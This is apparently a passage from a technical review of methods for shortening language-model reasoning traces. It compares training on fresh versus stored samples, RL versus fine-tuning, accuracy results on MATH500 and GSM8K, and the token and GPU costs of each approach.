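Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of fresh samples by changing only when the 7B model wrote its training data, keeping the loss and filter the same. In one version, the model wrote new responses before every update. In the other, it wrote enough responses for 50 updates at once, trained on them for one pass, and repeated this seven times. On MATH500, training on fresh samples quickly shortened the model's responses and preserved its accuracy. With the other method, responses became only modestly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

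This is the best-controlled evidence for fresh samples, but the loss of accuracy is surprisingly large, given that Lorup's two rounds of SFT on fixed sets left average accuracy almost unchanged. The two studies used different models and kept different samples, so it isn't clear which result is typical. Lorup's result at least shows that training on stored samples doesn't have to reduce accuracy much.

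Wang and colleagues developed implicit compression regularization, which runs ordinary correctness-based RL and gives extra weight to the shortest correct response in each group of eight. They also tested the extra weight by itself, which amounts to shortest-correct fine-tuning with fresh samples. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including the fixed-length penalty because it reached about the same length.

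| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 8,809 |
| RL with a fixed-length penalty | 66.3% | 4,712 |
| Fresh shortest-correct samples only | 68.4% | 4,815 |
| Correctness RL plus shortest-correct samples | 71.3% | 4,716 |

At nearly equal length, fine-tuning on fresh shortest-correct samples was 2 points more accurate than the length penalty. It cut length by 45% without a brevity reward or negative examples. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on fixed samples from the same model changed length on MATH500 by less than 0.1%. The two studies used different training problems, settings and output limits, so the whole gap can't be attributed to fresh sampling.

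The correctness reward added another 3 points. It does use negative examples, because GRPO lowers the probability of wrong responses, but the gain could also come from training on harder questions or from a stronger learning signal. In a related test in *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot AI compared its RL method with ReST, which repeatedly fine-tunes on the best newly sampled responses and ignores the rest. RL needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. This shows that negative examples help a model learn to solve problems, but because the aim was to solve harder problems with long reasoning, it doesn't show whether they also help the model write shorter responses.

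In Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in several ways and tested it on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K:

| Training | Samples | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.0% |
| SFT | Fixed | 87.6% |
| Offline GRPO | Fixed | 87.3% |
| DPO | Fixed | 94.2% |
| Online GRPO | Fresh | 93.7% |

None of these runs trained for brevity, so the accuracy losses didn't come from shortening the reasoning. The fixed traces also came from a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and training on another model's traces often lowers accuracy by itself. DPO kept its accuracy with fixed traces too, although its learning rate was a tenth of SFT's and it used about 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 examples for SFT. The table gives good reason to be cautious about fine-tuning heavily on another model's solutions,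 but it provides little evidence about training on a model's own short ones.

Nikolich and colleagues also compared how training changed the models' weights. Offline GRPO and SFT moved the weights in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, compared with 0.025 for online GRPO and SFT. They conclude that online RL differs more because of fresh sampling than because of the form of its loss. The runs shared a random seed, which makes the comparison fairer, but the similarities are hard to interpret because changing only the seed lowered the similarity between two SFT runs to between 0.07 and 0.36.

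The evidence best supports the explanation that RL shortens traces so effectively because it uses fresh samples. Negative examples matter more when the samples are old or when the goal includes solving more problems. The exact form of the length reward seems to matter less than keeping it weak enough, since a plain cut-off at 3,500 tokens did at least as well as more elaborate rewards.

### What fresh samples cost

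The settings used by Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many tokens each approach generates. Each step draws 8 responses to each of 64 questions, with at most 3,500 tokens per response, so a step generates up to 64 × 8 × 3,500 ≈ 1.8 million tokens. Response length stabilized after about 300 steps with on-policy SFT and about 500 with ThinkPrune. For the offline case, suppose a practitioner draws 16 responses to each of 5,000 questions under the same limit.

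| Plan | Responses | Tokens for one training run | Tokens for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed collection | 80,000 | 280 million | 280 million |
| On-policy SFT, 300 steps | 153,600 | 538 million | 2.7 billion |
| RL, 500 steps | 256,000 | 896 million | 4.5 billion |

These are upper limits, and online runs use less compute as the responses shorten. For a single run, the fixed collection takes about half as much compute as on-policy SFT, which isn't a decisive advantage. The advantage grows when a practitioner tries several losses, learning rates or selection rules, because the offline runs can share their samples.

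Several rounds of sampling also look better than one round with the same total number of responses. Suppose the log-length spread is 0.3, as in the earlier example, but the model learns only half of the reduction in log-length that its training examples show. One round of 32 correct samples per question gives training examples at 54% of the median length and shortens the model's responses to 73%. With four rounds of 8 samples, each round shortens the responses to 81% of their previous length, which leaves them at 0.81⁴, or about 43%, of the original. Because the later rounds generate shorter responses, the four rounds also use about a quarter fewer tokens in total.

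The calculation assumes that length keeps varying as much as before and that every sample is correct, so real gains would be smaller. It also leaves out the risk that errors build up over the rounds, so the practitioner would have to check for them after each one. Still, it suggests why a few rounds of offline pruning may capture much of the benefit of fresh sampling, as Lorup's two rounds seem to have done.

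Token counts don't include the compute used for training updates. Hong and colleagues needed about 10 GPU-hours to sample some 22,000 responses from a 7B model and train on pairs of them. Wan and colleagues ran 60 steps of RL on a 4B model using four A800 GPUs for 36 hours, or 144 GPU-hours, and needed twice that for an 8B model. With 16 responses to each of 64 questions per step, the 4B run generated about 61,000 responses. It therefore used about 14 times as many GPU-hours as Hong and colleagues did, for less than three times as many responses. Differences in the traces and software may explain part of the gap, but RL also has to compute gradients for every response, while offline training does so only for the selected ones.

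On-policy SFT avoids some of this compute and memory use because it computes gradients only on responses that pass the filter and needs no reference model in memory. On the same GPU, it used about half as much time and memory per step as ThinkPrune. It also needed fewer steps, so its total time was about 30% of ThinkPrune's.
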